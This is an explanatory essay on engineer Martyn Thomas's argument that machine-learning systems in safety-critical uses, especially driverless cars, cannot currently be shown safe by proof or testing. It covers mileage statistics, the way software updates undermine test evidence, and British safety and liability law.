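# Martyn Thomas on AI and unverifiable software in critical systems

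## The standard Thomas applies to software, and why machine learning fails to meet it

Martyn Thomas (born 1948) is a British software engineer who has spent much of his career on safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, railway signals and radiotherapy machines, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. He holds that anyone who puts software into such a system must show, with evidence that others can check, that the risk is under control. This requirement is harder to meet with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software's behaviour is set by training on data instead of by rules that programmers write. Thomas has said fairly little in public about AI, so much of his argument about it has to be inferred from his views on ordinary software.

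Thomas formed those views while working in software. He graduated in biochemistry from University College London in 1969 and went straight to work in its computer centre. In 1983 he and David Bean founded Praxis, a company in Bath that, according to Archives of IT (2018), made its name by commercially using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving properties of it. Deloitte bought Praxis in 1992. Thomas left Deloitte in 1997 and worked as a consultant and as an expert witness in software lawsuits. He later joined the board of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, and in 2015 became the first IT Livery Company Professor at Gresham College, which gives free public lectures in London. In his Gresham lecture *How Can Software Be So Hard?*, Thomas (2016) used examples from failed projects and the litigation that followed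 them to explain why software so often disappoints its buyers.

### Specification, proof and the safety case

Suppose two railway lines cross and a signal guards each of them. To prevent collisions, the engineers require that the software controlling the signals never turn both green at once. This rule is part of a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. The specification must also state when a waiting train gets a green signal, because software that kept both signals red forever would satisfy the first rule.

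Verification means showing, by analysis, proof or testing, that the system meets its specification. Suppose the program starts with both signals red, may turn either one red at any time, and may turn a signal green only while the other is red. A formal proof of the rule that both signals are never green together has two steps. The first shows that the starting state obeys the rule. The second shows that no permitted change leads from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it, since that would require turning one signal green while the other is already green. Every state the program can reach is therefore safe, in whatever order the trains arrive, whereas a tester who watched the junction for a month would check only the sequences that occurred.

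The proof covers only the program. Safety also depends on the lamps showing the colour that the software commands, drivers stopping at red, and the check never letting two simultaneous requests through. Assurance is the process of justifying confidence in the whole system. In many industries the result is a safety case, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. The practice is about six decades old, and nuclear, defence and automotive engineers are among those who have relied on it.

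### Guilty until proven innocent

Thomas helped extend this way of working to software in general. He sat on the committee that wrote the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007), which he edited with Daniel Jackson and Lynette Millett. The committee wanted people to treat software as "guilty until proven innocent", meaning that the developer has to convince the certifier or regulator that the software is dependable, and it isn't enough that nobody has found a fault yet.

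Under the National Research Council committee's formula, the developer must provide explicit claims, evidence and expertise. An explicit claim states the properties the system will have, the assumptions about its surroundings on which they depend, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number. "The interlock is reliable" would not qualify, but "With working lamps and drivers who obey red, the junction will show conflicting greens less than once in so many million hours" might. The assumptions deserve as much care as the number. The committee cited the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was dependable on that rocket but failed catastrophically on Ariane 5, whose flight no longer matched the software's assumptions.

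The evidence takes the form of a dependability case, which is similar to a safety case. It argues that the system has the required properties if the assumptions hold. The committee expected the case to combine tests with analysis, because testing alone rarely establishes high levels of dependability. It also wanted outsiders to be able to review the case for at most a tenth of the cost of constructing it. A record of good process would not be enough, since even the best-run organisation can produce seriously flawed software. The committee called for expertise because it prescribed no method, language or tool. Developers may choose their own, provided they know the best practices and can justify departing from them.

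So the standard bans no technique, including machine learning, but in practice it favors small, simple components. The committee thought that developers could probably get compelling evidence at reasonable cost only for small components, and it urged them to rely on one or a few simple components for each critical property. Thomas gave an example of the faults complexity can cause. In one car design, pressing the brake pedal with the radio on while a rear window was moving set off the airbags. Engineers found the fault by simulating the electronics. Where developers cannot reach the required dependability at an acceptable cost, the committee advised cutting the system's functions and, if that fails, accepting that it may not be possible to build the system with present technology. It expected many systems that society would want in the following decade to fall into this class.

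The committee's standard rests on the experience of the safety industries and on reasoning about where the burden of proof should lie. Nobody had measured accident rates with and without it. The committee acknowledged that software engineering lacked reliable data on failures and on which development methods work, so it declined to endorse particular methods.

### Software that its makers can prove correct

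In his lecture of 2 May 2017, *Making Software 'Correct by Construction'*, Thomas (2017) set out to show that software engineers can meet this standard. He gave three criteria for correct software: it must carry out the required functions and do nothing else, it must keep working for all possible inputs, and there must be very strong, independently verifiable evidence of both. The first criterion implies an unambiguous statement of every required function. Thomas argued that ordinary English cannot provide one, and he cited the tax laws of every country as proof.

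In "correct by construction" development, engineers gather this evidence as they build the software. They write the specification in a mathematical notation, which lets them look for gaps and contradictions before any code exists. They refine it into a design and check each step against the last. In the projects Thomas described, they write the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language, and attach to each piece of code a contract stating what it must do. Software tools turn the code and contracts into many small logical statements and try to prove each one.

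The showpiece was Tokeneer, a system that controls the door of a secure room by comparing a visitor's fingerprint with data on a pass. In 2002 the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked the former Praxis team to rebuild its core software, to find out whether high assurance was affordable. The agency's independent assessors reported no defects, and productivity was higher than on any earlier NSA project. The agency suspected that the result was due to the team's expertise, so it gave three students who had never used the specification language about two weeks of training and twelve weeks to extend the system. Nobody found defects in their work either. After the NSA published the whole project in 2008, academic researchers found a few errors.

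Two further projects show the method at a larger scale. The security software behind the MULTOS smart card ran to 100,000 lines, and users reported four defects in its first year, or 0.04 per thousand lines. Thomas told an audience in February 2016 that software typically enters service with more than ten defects per thousand lines. That is roughly 250 times the MULTOS rate, but the comparison is inexact because his figure counts defects present and the MULTOS figure counts only those reported. The air traffic control system iFACTS, in full use over the United Kingdom since December 2011, generates more than 150,000 statements to prove, and the tools prove almost 99% of them automatically. But those proofs mainly concern type safety, which rules out errors such as a value outside its permitted range. They do not establish that iFACTS always gives controllers the right answer. So even the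 best conventional software has proof of only some properties and relies on other kinds of evidence for the rest.

Most of these results come from the company Thomas founded, though he had left before the Tokeneer experiment began, and the NSA supervised it. He has acknowledged the limits of formal methods. The National Research Council committee found that they had proved effective only for small to medium-sized critical systems, and Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, conceded that not every attempt to deploy them had been a complete success.

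### Behaviour that nobody specified

*Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas, 2017), delivered on 13 June 2017, six weeks after the lecture on correct software, discusses systems that people build quite differently. Thomas accepted that machines could be intelligent. He sided with the computing pioneer Alan Turing against the usual arguments that a machine could never think, and dismissed the idea that unknown quantum effects prevent machines from matching the human brain. But one passage near the start hints at a problem. Turing had remarked in a 1952 broadcast that people stop calling a process thinking once they can see its causes and effects. If that is right, Thomas said, making a thinking machine means making one that does interesting things without our quite understanding how.

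He then explained where a neural network, the most widely used kind of machine learning system, gets its behaviour. Each artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies every one by a weight, adds the results together with a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*s are the inputs, the *w*s the weights and *b* the bias. A deep network connects many layers of such neurons. To train it, developers feed it large amounts of data, such as photographs that people have tagged with what they show, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are as good as it can make them. The weights determine how the trained network behaves, but programmers did not choose them individually and cannot tell by reading them what the network will do with a new photograph.

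To describe the consequences, Thomas relied on a report that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had published that April. He listed seven problems from it that researchers had yet to solve. They included whether users could get an intelligible explanation of a system's results, whether better methods of verification could justify more confidence in deployment, and how to make the systems resistant to cyberattack. The others were privacy, messy and biased data, telling causes from correlations, and safe collaboration with people. He expected the problems to keep researchers busy for many years. He pointed out that Turing had seen the difficulty in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, though still able "to some extent" to predict its behaviour. Thomas observed that the extent to which this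 behaviour could be predicted was still a research question.

The criteria in Thomas's May lecture imply that the neural network in his June lecture has no specification, though he did not say so explicitly. For a camera system that must recognise a person on the railway line, it is easy to state the requirement that the train must brake for people. But a specification of the software has to cover its actual inputs, which are arrays of pixels, and nobody can write down which of the countless possible arrays show a person. The tagged photographs used in place of that definition give the correct answer only for the examples, so a verifier has no complete specification to check the network against. Two decades earlier, Morgan and Austin (1995) had stated directly in *Safety critical neural networks* that there were no "rigid" ways of specifying neural networks, meaning ways not open to misinterpretation.

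Verifying the program code does not help much. In an April 2016 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Mike Ellims noted that the code that runs a network may be free of bugs while the dependability of the finished system still rests on the quality of the training and test data. Tools like those for SPARK could show that such code never divides by zero, but not that the system will detect a person on the track.

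In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, written in response to an email debate in the autumn of 2000, Harper argued that it is a mistake to demand of AI a kind of proof that no theory of the world can have. Formal methods, on this view, prove only that an implementation matches its description. Whether the description calls for the right behaviour in the world is an empirical question, for conventional software as well as for AI. This has considerable force, since Thomas's own committee held that coding errors cause only a tiny proportion of software failures and that mistaken requirements cause far more. Harper's argument weakens the case for insisting on formal proof of learned behaviour, but not the 2007 study's demand for an explicit claim and for evidence that outsiders can assess.

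Another option is to ensure that the critical property does not depend on the learned component. In the same debate, Harper passed on engineers' advice to redesign the system without the AI or else isolate the AI behind conventional interlocks, and to withdraw from the project if neither was possible. Isolation fits the committee's preference for small, simple guardians. If a neural network proposes which train should go first and the old interlock still decides whether a signal may turn green, the proof about conflicting green signals still holds, however badly the network behaves. Isolation does not work where only the learned component can recognise the danger, as with the person on the line.

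Some networks are less opaque than others. In a mailing-list post, *AI and safety* (2018), the safety specialist Peter Ladkin recalled that NASA and Boeing had successfully flown an MD-11 airliner with neural networks in its flight controls. His answer was "maybe" for networks whose training ends before use, provided engineers can supply the mathematical functions that establish the stability of a control system, and no for networks that keep learning in flight. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Ladkin still called it an open question how to verify and validate machine learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

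### What Thomas has said about AI

Thomas drew no such line between permissible and impermissible networks. In June 2017 he expected AI to spread through industry and commerce and to disrupt work more than most people foresaw. He thought it could make costly professional services far more widely available and bring great wealth, or else widen inequality. He said the Royal Society's open questions "should (and possibly will)" limit how quickly and widely machine learning came into use. But although he expected driverless vehicles would probably arrive later than forecast, he said regulation always lags behind technology, and he thought it likely that organisations would use AI systems "long before the technology on which they are based is demonstrably safe". He expected proof that the systems were secure and did not discriminate unfairly to come just as late.

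The dated record of his statements on AI is short:

- **September–October 2000:** Thomas contributed to the email debate about intelligent systems to which Harper responded. Harper lists him among the participants but quotes none of his words.
- **22 April 2016:** Thomas asked the safety engineers' mailing list what assumptions a safety case would need if it rested on testing a machine learning system.
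- **13 June 2017:** He gave the Gresham lecture on artificial intelligence, which also touched on warnings about superintelligence.
- **24 October 2017:** He followed it with a lecture on driverless cars.
- **27 June 2023:** Thomas (2023), in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, restated the duty of those who create risks to control them and added, "AI doesn't change that."

This leaves one two-sentence post for the years 2018 to 2026. An undated Physics Forums profile under the name MartynThomas also contains the general principle that software engineers should "prove the critical properties before putting anyone's safety or security at risk", but does not mention AI. Thomas has not categorically rejected machine learning in any known statement, though a strict reader could infer a ban from this principle, since nobody can currently prove the critical properties of many learned systems.

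## Why testing cannot show that a driverless car is safe enough

In *Is Society Ready for Driverless Cars?*, Thomas (2017) asked how safe a driverless car must be before anyone may use it on public roads. He focused mainly on what the engineering body SAE calls Level 5, a car that can drive itself on any road, in any traffic and weather. A Level 4 car drives itself only in certain conditions, such as in one city that its makers have mapped.

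As "one possible criterion" for licensing a new model, Thomas suggested that its maker should have enough evidence for 99% confidence that the car is no more dangerous than the average human driver, whatever the road, traffic or weather. He used a figure of 1.8 deaths per billion miles for the human driver. He called the criterion challenging and said it might be impractical to meet through testing alone, even if large fleets drove billions of miles. He did not calculate the required test distance in the lecture, but it can be calculated from his two figures.

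### The distance a test fleet must drive

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λ*n*)

If the car is exactly as dangerous as the benchmark, λ is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹. The tester wants a distance so long that such a car would have only a 1% chance of completing it without a death. Setting the expression equal to 0.01 gives

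*n* = −ln(0.01) / (1.8 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 2.6 billion miles

Here, 99% confidence means that a car no safer than the benchmark would pass by luck at most once in a hundred trials. The numerator, −ln(0.01), is about 4.6, the same multiplier that Thomas (2017) gave as an engineer's rule of thumb in his January lecture, *Safety-Critical Systems*. If one person dies during the trial, the trial has to cover the distance at which a benchmark car would have a 1% chance of causing one death or none. That raises the multiplier to about 6.6 and the distance to 3.7 billion miles.

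Good cars can easily fail such a test. A car twice as safe as the benchmark would cause an average of 2.3 deaths in 2.6 billion miles, so it would have only a 10% chance of finishing with none. A manufacturer that wanted a fair chance of passing would need to plan a much longer test.

The required distance also depends heavily on the benchmark. Thomas took 1.8 from the cars column of a chart that compared cars with walking, cycling and motorcycling, so it seems to count only people killed inside cars. A pedestrian killed by a car would be counted under walking. That is the wrong count for licensing a driverless car, which has to be safe for the people around it too. The lecture also gives a total of 1,730 road deaths in Great Britain in 2015. According to the Department for Transport, British vehicles covered about 327 billion miles in 2016. Together, these figures give roughly 5.3 deaths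 per billion miles, which reduces the required distance to about 870 million miles. Thomas's slides for the same lecture use another benchmark, two to three fatal accidents per billion miles. He admitted that the figures were hard to reconcile.

The table applies the same formula to several benchmarks. The American rates come from the RAND study discussed below. The British rates other than Thomas's are rough, because they combine 2015 casualties with 2016 mileage.

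| Benchmark for human drivers | Rate per billion miles | Miles for 99% confidence, no events | Miles for 99% confidence, one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, Thomas's figure | 1.8 | 2.6 billion | 3.7 billion |
| All road deaths, Great Britain | about 5.3 | 870 million | 1.3 billion |
| All road deaths, United States | 10.9 | 420 million | 610 million |
| Injury accidents reported to police, Great Britain | about 430 | 11 million | 15 million |
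| Reported injuries, United States | 770 | 6 million | 8.6 million |
| Reported crashes, United States | 1,900 | 2.4 million | 3.5 million |

### The RAND study

Thomas supported his conclusion with *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That rate covers all road deaths, including those of motorcyclists, and is about six times the rate Thomas used.

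Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. (The same fleet would need about 117 years for the 2.6 billion miles that follow from Thomas's figures.) But they expected real cars to kill some people, so they also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it had a lower death rate than human drivers. If its true rate were 20% lower, about 5 billion miles would give it an even chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100 cars. Showing an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles.

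*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo had all used the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the binomial distribution. It also matters little for the figure of 5 billion miles, because a fleet would cause about 43 deaths over that distance and Kalra and Paddock considered the approximation acceptable above 30 deaths.

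Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot studies. Even then, they thought some uncertainty would remain. The reliability researcher Strigini (2021) remarked that the limits of testing were not news, since he and Bev Littlewood had made the general argument in 1993. He concluded that engineers must also count the evidence they have from before the first test drive.

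Testing can show that software meets a modest reliability target. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, Thomas (2020) defended testing to colleagues who dismissed the idea of measuring software reliability. He pointed out that if users can tolerate one failure in 1,000 hours, about 200 days of fault-free testing gives 99% confidence that the software is reliable enough. The safety software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed, and it was feasible to demonstrate this statistically. Aircraft software, however, has a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take around 500,000 years of testing to demonstrate.

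### What a road test has to assume

In April 2016, during a System Safety mailing list discussion of the RAND report, Thomas (2016) asked in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* what a safety case based on testing a machine learning system would have to assume. He answered the question for software in general in a lecture the following January, listing three assumptions behind any claim based on failure-free running: the software will receive the same mix of inputs as it did during the test, the testers detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and nobody changed the software. If any of these assumptions is false, the failure-free hours or miles do not support the claim.

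The mix of inputs is a particular problem for a learned system, because its training examples may leave out whole kinds of situation. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, showed a picture of a car that a network stopped recognising after a change so slight that it had to be magnified to be seen. A network that handles one scene correctly may therefore fail on another that looks the same to a person, so testers cannot easily tell when they have covered a kind of situation.

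Test roads must also represent the roads customers will drive on. Thomas wanted his criterion to hold in snow, heavy rain, motorway roadworks and single-track lanes, because he thought it impractical to ban driverless cars in those conditions. But an average over all miles can hide a weakness in a rare condition. If snow made up 1% of the miles and a regulator wanted the 2.6 billion miles in snow alone, the fleet would have to drive 260 billion miles in total.

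Driverless cars would also change how other people behave on the road. Thomas expected pedestrians to step out in front of them once they knew that the cars would stop, and human drivers to force them to give way. In the 2016 discussion, he suggested that cyclists might get used to driverless cars passing them at a generous distance, and then have more accidents with human drivers who pass closer. Accidents could rise overall even though the driverless cars hit fewer cyclists. He therefore asked whether the safety argument should cover the whole road system instead of comparing one kind of car with another. The engineer Mike Ellims replied that human error is the main cause of road accidents, so much safer cars might instead be a reason to stop people driving, though he thought the answer on the wider effects was "who knows" at the time (Ellims 2016).

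Early road tests had a safety driver who took over when necessary. Google reported in December 2015 that its systems had disengaged 341 times in 424,331 miles on public roads, or about once every 1,200 miles. To record failures, engineers had to work out what the car would have done if nobody had intervened, so part of the evidence from such tests is a reconstruction.

### How an update undermines the evidence

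The assumption that nobody changes the software is the hardest to meet. Thomas estimated that a driverless car would contain well over 100 million lines of software with many thousands of errors, and that its makers would have to update the software at least as often as Microsoft updates its products. He said new software could invalidate all the testing done before the car was licensed.

A larger fleet does not solve this problem. Ten thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 2.6 billion miles in about five years. If they received new software every month, they would drive only about 42 million miles on each version.

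According to Ellims, Google reran all its earlier driving in simulation after a change. Thomas replied that this was not enough. Even if Google had somehow shown that its car was secure against every possible attack, it would have to show this again after the change, and he had heard of no feasible way to do so. Ellims later explained that he had meant simulation only for the driving software, such as object detection. He thought designers should deal with attacks in other ways, such as separating the controls from the entertainment system. He also reported that Tesla could run new software on customers' cars alongside the software in control, without letting it act, and he could not decide whether this was brilliant, stupid or evil. This collects miles before an update takes effect, but because the new software does not control the car, it cannot show the consequences of that software's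 decisions, which a safety test is supposed to measure.

According to Thomas, earlier evidence remains valid after a change only if the developers can prove that the change does not affect the failure rate. Such a proof is realistic for some conventional software. Thomas (2015) reported in *Should We Trust Computers?* that the tools for the air traffic system iFACTS can redo its proofs in 15 minutes after a change. Engineers have no comparable proof that a retrained neural network will drive at least as well as its predecessor, because retraining can alter all its weights at once.

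His rule that all other earlier evidence becomes irrelevant is probably too strict. If the software change was small, ten million good miles with last month's version are some reason to trust this month's. But engineers have to judge how much, so the 99% figure then depends on their judgement as well as on the miles.

### Failures that arrive together

The mileage formula treats deaths as separate events that occur at a steady rate. This describes ordinary road accidents fairly well, but Thomas also worried about a fault or an attack that affects many cars at once. Criminals who broke into the systems of a manufacturer or one of its suppliers could install ransomware across the fleet. A faulty update could reach every car just as quickly.

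Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that attackers seize control of a fleet and kill 10,000 people. That averages 100 deaths a year, but there is about a 90% chance that ten years of records would show none of them. The numbers are invented, but in general a long safe record contains very little information about rare events that affect every car at once.

Satellite positioning is another shared weakness. Thomas said that jammers were cheap and easy to obtain. He said lorry drivers used them to hide their movements from employers, criminals used them to stop the police tracking stolen goods, and the police used them to conceal their own activities. Many jammers have a far longer range than the user needs and interfere with other vehicles nearby. Cheap simulators can also broadcast false position signals. When the satellite signal is jammed, every car in the area loses it at the same moment,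 although a car with other sensors need not crash.

Engineers often guard against failure by duplicating equipment, which works only if the duplicates fail independently. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would all fail together once in a billion uses if their failures were unrelated. But an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Thomas cited, undermined the assumption that programs written by separate teams fail independently. Cars that run identical software are even less independent, since a situation that makes one fail will tend to make the others fail too.

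Thomas had worked through the same problem for other infrastructure years earlier. He chaired the study behind the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011), which examined how far society relied on satellite positioning. Data networks, financial systems, shipping, railways and the emergency services all used the signals, often without an adequate backup, so one failure could stop services that people expected to be independent. In the magazine article *Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, Thomas called the result an "accidental system" with a single point of failure, which nobody oversaw. Sea trials had shown that a jammed receiver might shut down or, worse, display a plausible but wrong position. He wanted important services to have a second source of position and time that would fail independently, such as ground-based radio transmitters. Another satellite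 system would not be an adequate backup, because the same jammer or solar storm could disrupt both.

The parallel with cars is close, and Thomas's slides predicted that driverless cars would be critical national infrastructure. The same reasoning would apply to power companies or hospitals that all relied on one supplier's AI model, though this is an inference from his work on satellites, which was not about AI.

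### Analysis and proof

Thomas concluded that testing alone cannot provide high assurance and that "evidence from rigorous analysis and proof is essential". In the lecture he said this about cybersecurity, but in 2015 he had made the general case using the example of a program that calculates 1/(*a* − *b*). The program may pass a million tests in which *a* and *b* differ and still fail the first time they are equal, because it then divides by zero. Analysing the code finds this fault without any testing.

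Proof can protect the parts of a driverless car that engineers can specify, such as the software that receives updates or passes commands to the brakes. Another member of the mailing list, Squair (2016), saw a solid economic case for proving the communication protocols of connected devices, since many attacks exploit bugs in them. For the learned parts, Ellims suspected that engineers would need some kind of statistical evidence instead, and admitted that getting it was a major problem. Thomas's remedy therefore doesn't cover the part of the car that recognises pedestrians, which is where the mileage argument matters most. That part depends too much on its training to be proved correct, and fatal failures are too rare for testing to show that it is safe enough.

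### What the record of driverless taxis can show

Driverless taxis are a serious objection to this argument. Their operators gather evidence in ordinary service, without a safety driver, and a large fleet can cover in a few years a distance that would have taken RAND's 100 test cars more than a century. Bishop (2016) also suggested on the mailing list that crashes, rather than deaths, might be the important measure, since seat belts and airbags will go on preventing many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of RAND's results, driving 100 cars for 10,000 miles each could be enough to show with 95% confidence that they match human drivers on that measure.

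Bishop returned to the idea in March 2018, after a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Thomas (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, set three conditions for it. Driverless and human-driven cars must face a similar mix of hazards, their accidents must be reported and classified in the same way, and what is measured must be a strong indicator of what matters. He warned that a driverless car might have far fewer scrapes but more accidents that cause serious injuries.

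A taxi company can meet some of these conditions by comparing its cars with human drivers on the same streets and counting injuries instead of scrapes. Differences in reporting may even make the taxis look worse by comparison, because human drivers leave many accidents unreported. Kalra and Paddock put the American injury rate at 77 per 100 million miles on reported figures and about 103 after allowing for unreported injuries. If a taxi fleet had a much lower injury rate over tens of millions of miles, and the comparison was fair, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

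Such a result would still not meet Thomas's criterion. Most fatal accidents in Britain happen on rural roads, according to the figures in his lecture, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on many of the roads where people die. The result would also combine data from many versions of the software and provide almost no evidence about the risk of an attack on the whole fleet.

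But a taxi that works only in one city does not need to be safe on a snowy country lane. A claim limited to certain streets, speeds and weather would fit the National Research Council committee's formula. He also did not weigh the harm his criterion could do. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that if driverless cars really are safer, failing to recognise it means human drivers go on causing deaths that could have been avoided. For a limited service, it is more sensible to demand an injury record, backed by analysis of the update system and other shared parts, than billions of miles without a death.

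### His forecasts

In 2017 Thomas thought it certain that many cars would be driving themselves on British roads, with little or no human supervision, "well before 2027". That was too early. The Science Media Centre's *Driverless taxis coming to London* described Britain in early 2026 as still preparing for its first driverless taxi services on public roads. Waymo planned to start a pilot in London that April, and Wayve planned to follow with Uber later in the year. A pilot with 100 taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need just over two years without an injury accident to show with 99% confidence that it matched the British average in the table. To show the same for deaths, it would need about 170 years without one.

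Thomas was more cautious than the car industry about Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves everywhere. Most companies then planned to have them by about 2025, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected production by 2019. Both dates passed without such a car. Thomas said that building one and showing that it was as safe as a human driver would take at least a decade and maybe far longer, which means October 2027 at the earliest. He also predicted that commercial pressure and competition between nations would put Level 5 cars on public roads long before anyone had proved them safe enough. The London pilots can't show whether this second prediction was right, because a taxi confined to one city is a Level 4 car.

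## Who must produce the evidence, and who pays when a system fails

If neither proof nor testing can show that a learned system is safe, someone has to bear the uncertainty. In his mailing-list post of 27 June 2023, Thomas said that those who create the risk should have to control it adequately and provide evidence that they have done so.

Thomas was replying to a dispute about whether AI had made the existing rules obsolete. The engineer Les Chambers had told the list that neural networks were eliminating safety functions, verification and code reviews, and that the regulators of safety-critical software might become redundant. Bertrand Ricque, a standards expert at the aerospace company Safran, wanted to see far lower error rates before he discussed whether such networks were acceptable. Chambers thought it foolish to wait. Steve Tockey then argued that computers could never match human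 intelligence. Thomas answered that "AI doesn't change that", which holds whichever of them was right.

Thomas's post describes two duties, to control a risk and to show that it has been controlled, and a company can meet one without the other. A careful manufacturer may have controlled a risk but kept records too poor to show it, while another company may have extensive evidence about a system that is still dangerous.

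### What is "reasonably practicable"

Thomas cited no law in the post, but British safety law, which he knew from the board of the Health and Safety Executive, contains versions of both duties. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people whom their business may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had explained that phrase in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after the collapse of an underground roadway killed a miner. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Put roughly as a formula, the employer must take the precaution unless

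*C* > *k* × Δ*p* × *V*

where *C* is the cost, Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of harm, *V* is the value of avoiding that harm, and *k* is a number above 1 that stands for "grossly". The Act gives no value for *k*. Suppose a £1 million redesign would remove a 1-in-100 chance of one death, and avoiding a death is worth £2 million. The expected benefit is £20,000, a fiftieth of the cost, so the employer could probably decline. If the redesign removed a 1-in-4 chance, the benefit would be £500,000, and a court might well expect the employer to pay.

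Section 40 of the Act also reverses the usual burden of proof in a criminal trial. Once prosecutors have proved that a business exposed people to a risk, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This matters for machine learning because often nobody can estimate Δ*p* well. That uncertainty would normally help the accused, but under section 40 it may lead to their conviction.

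This comes close to Thomas's second duty, except that it takes effect only when somebody prosecutes. The Act does not generally make a company submit evidence before it starts. Some industries have stricter rules, as the engineer Roger Kemp explained in *Regulating the safety of autonomous vehicles using artificial intelligence* (2018). The nuclear regulator assesses safety cases before a power plant may open. British rail networks generally want a proof of safety for each new type of train, underwritten by an independent body. This can cost millions of pounds and take more than a year for the electrical and electronic systems alone.

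Cars go through type approval instead, in which a national authority tests a dozen or more pre-production vehicles against technical requirements. In 2018 Kemp found no equivalent process for the software that replaces the driver. He saw no logical reason to treat a driverless car differently from an automated train. The 1974 Act does not fill this gap, because the duties it places on manufacturers mainly concern equipment for use at work, which does not include family cars.

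### Liability when software replaces a person

Five days before Thomas's post, the safety researcher Philip Koopman proposed a rule for deciding who pays. Where AI replaces human judgement, he argued, the manufacturer should owe the same duty of care as the person the AI replaced. If an AI-driven car runs a red light and hits someone, a court would ask only whether a reasonable driver would have stopped. The injured person would not need to find the fault among millions of weights, and judges could rely on decades of case law about reasonable behaviour.

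Koopman wanted the rule to cover people whom a manufacturer had asked to supervise an AI under impossible conditions. He called this a "moral crumple zone", because the supervisor takes the blame for a failure much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. He described his rule as a minimum requirement that would not be enough to make AI safe. For instance, it would not make a manufacturer pay for an accident that no reasonable person could have avoided, even if a better machine could have.

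Peter Ladkin replied the same day, asking what was so special about machine learning and why the rule shouldn't apply to all software. Most users cannot read the engineering specification of any program, so ordinary software is already a black box to them. He also doubted that the law would change, because software suppliers had successfully defended the "shrink-wrap warranty", licence terms under which they accept no liability for damage, for more than four decades.

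Ladkin's first point is persuasive, and Thomas's principle likewise applies to all kinds of software. Ladkin's second point applies better to financial losses than to deaths, because under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 British businesses cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. An injured person still has to prove the negligence, which is the harder task.

Thomas had discussed that difficulty in his October 2017 lecture on driverless cars. After an accident, he said, victims, insurers and society need to establish the cause so that liability and any criminal penalty fall on the right party. Driverless cars record a lot of data about their operation, but manufacturers regarded it as confidential. He called for an international standard on what data a car must record, how manufacturers must preserve and present it, and how investigators can be sure that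 nobody has altered it.

Thomas did not expect manufacturers to volunteer this evidence. He said they would try to minimise their liability and might write software to deceive regulators, as Volkswagen had admitted doing in emissions tests. When a failure involves a learned component, even complete data may not establish the cause.

He also predicted that the human driver would be blamed for some accidents in Level 4 cars and in Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a driver ready to take over. People who rarely drive lose their skill, and people who watch a machine get bored. He noted that even professional pilots had ignored alarms and flown sound aircraft into the sea. Some of the car accidents would really be caused by software faults, a badly designed interface, or a manufacturer's wrong assumption about how alert the driver would be. He was describing Koopman's moral crumple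 zone without using the term.

A claim against Toyota shows how much it can cost to find evidence that software caused an accident. Some owners had reported that their cars accelerated by themselves. Thomas and his co-authors write in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020) that NASA specialists spent several person-years looking for a software cause and found none. An expert witness, Michael Barr, then spent about three person-years finding a bug that could have caused the acceleration. Toyota still disputed that the bug had caused it. Few injured drivers could afford such an investigation on their own.

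### The presumption that computers work correctly

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document from evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that the section served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Computers then fell under an old presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly, which courts had applied to speedometers and traffic lights.

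The Law Commission asked how a defendant could produce evidence of a malfunction without knowing how the machine worked, but it trusted courts not to convict people merely for lacking such evidence.

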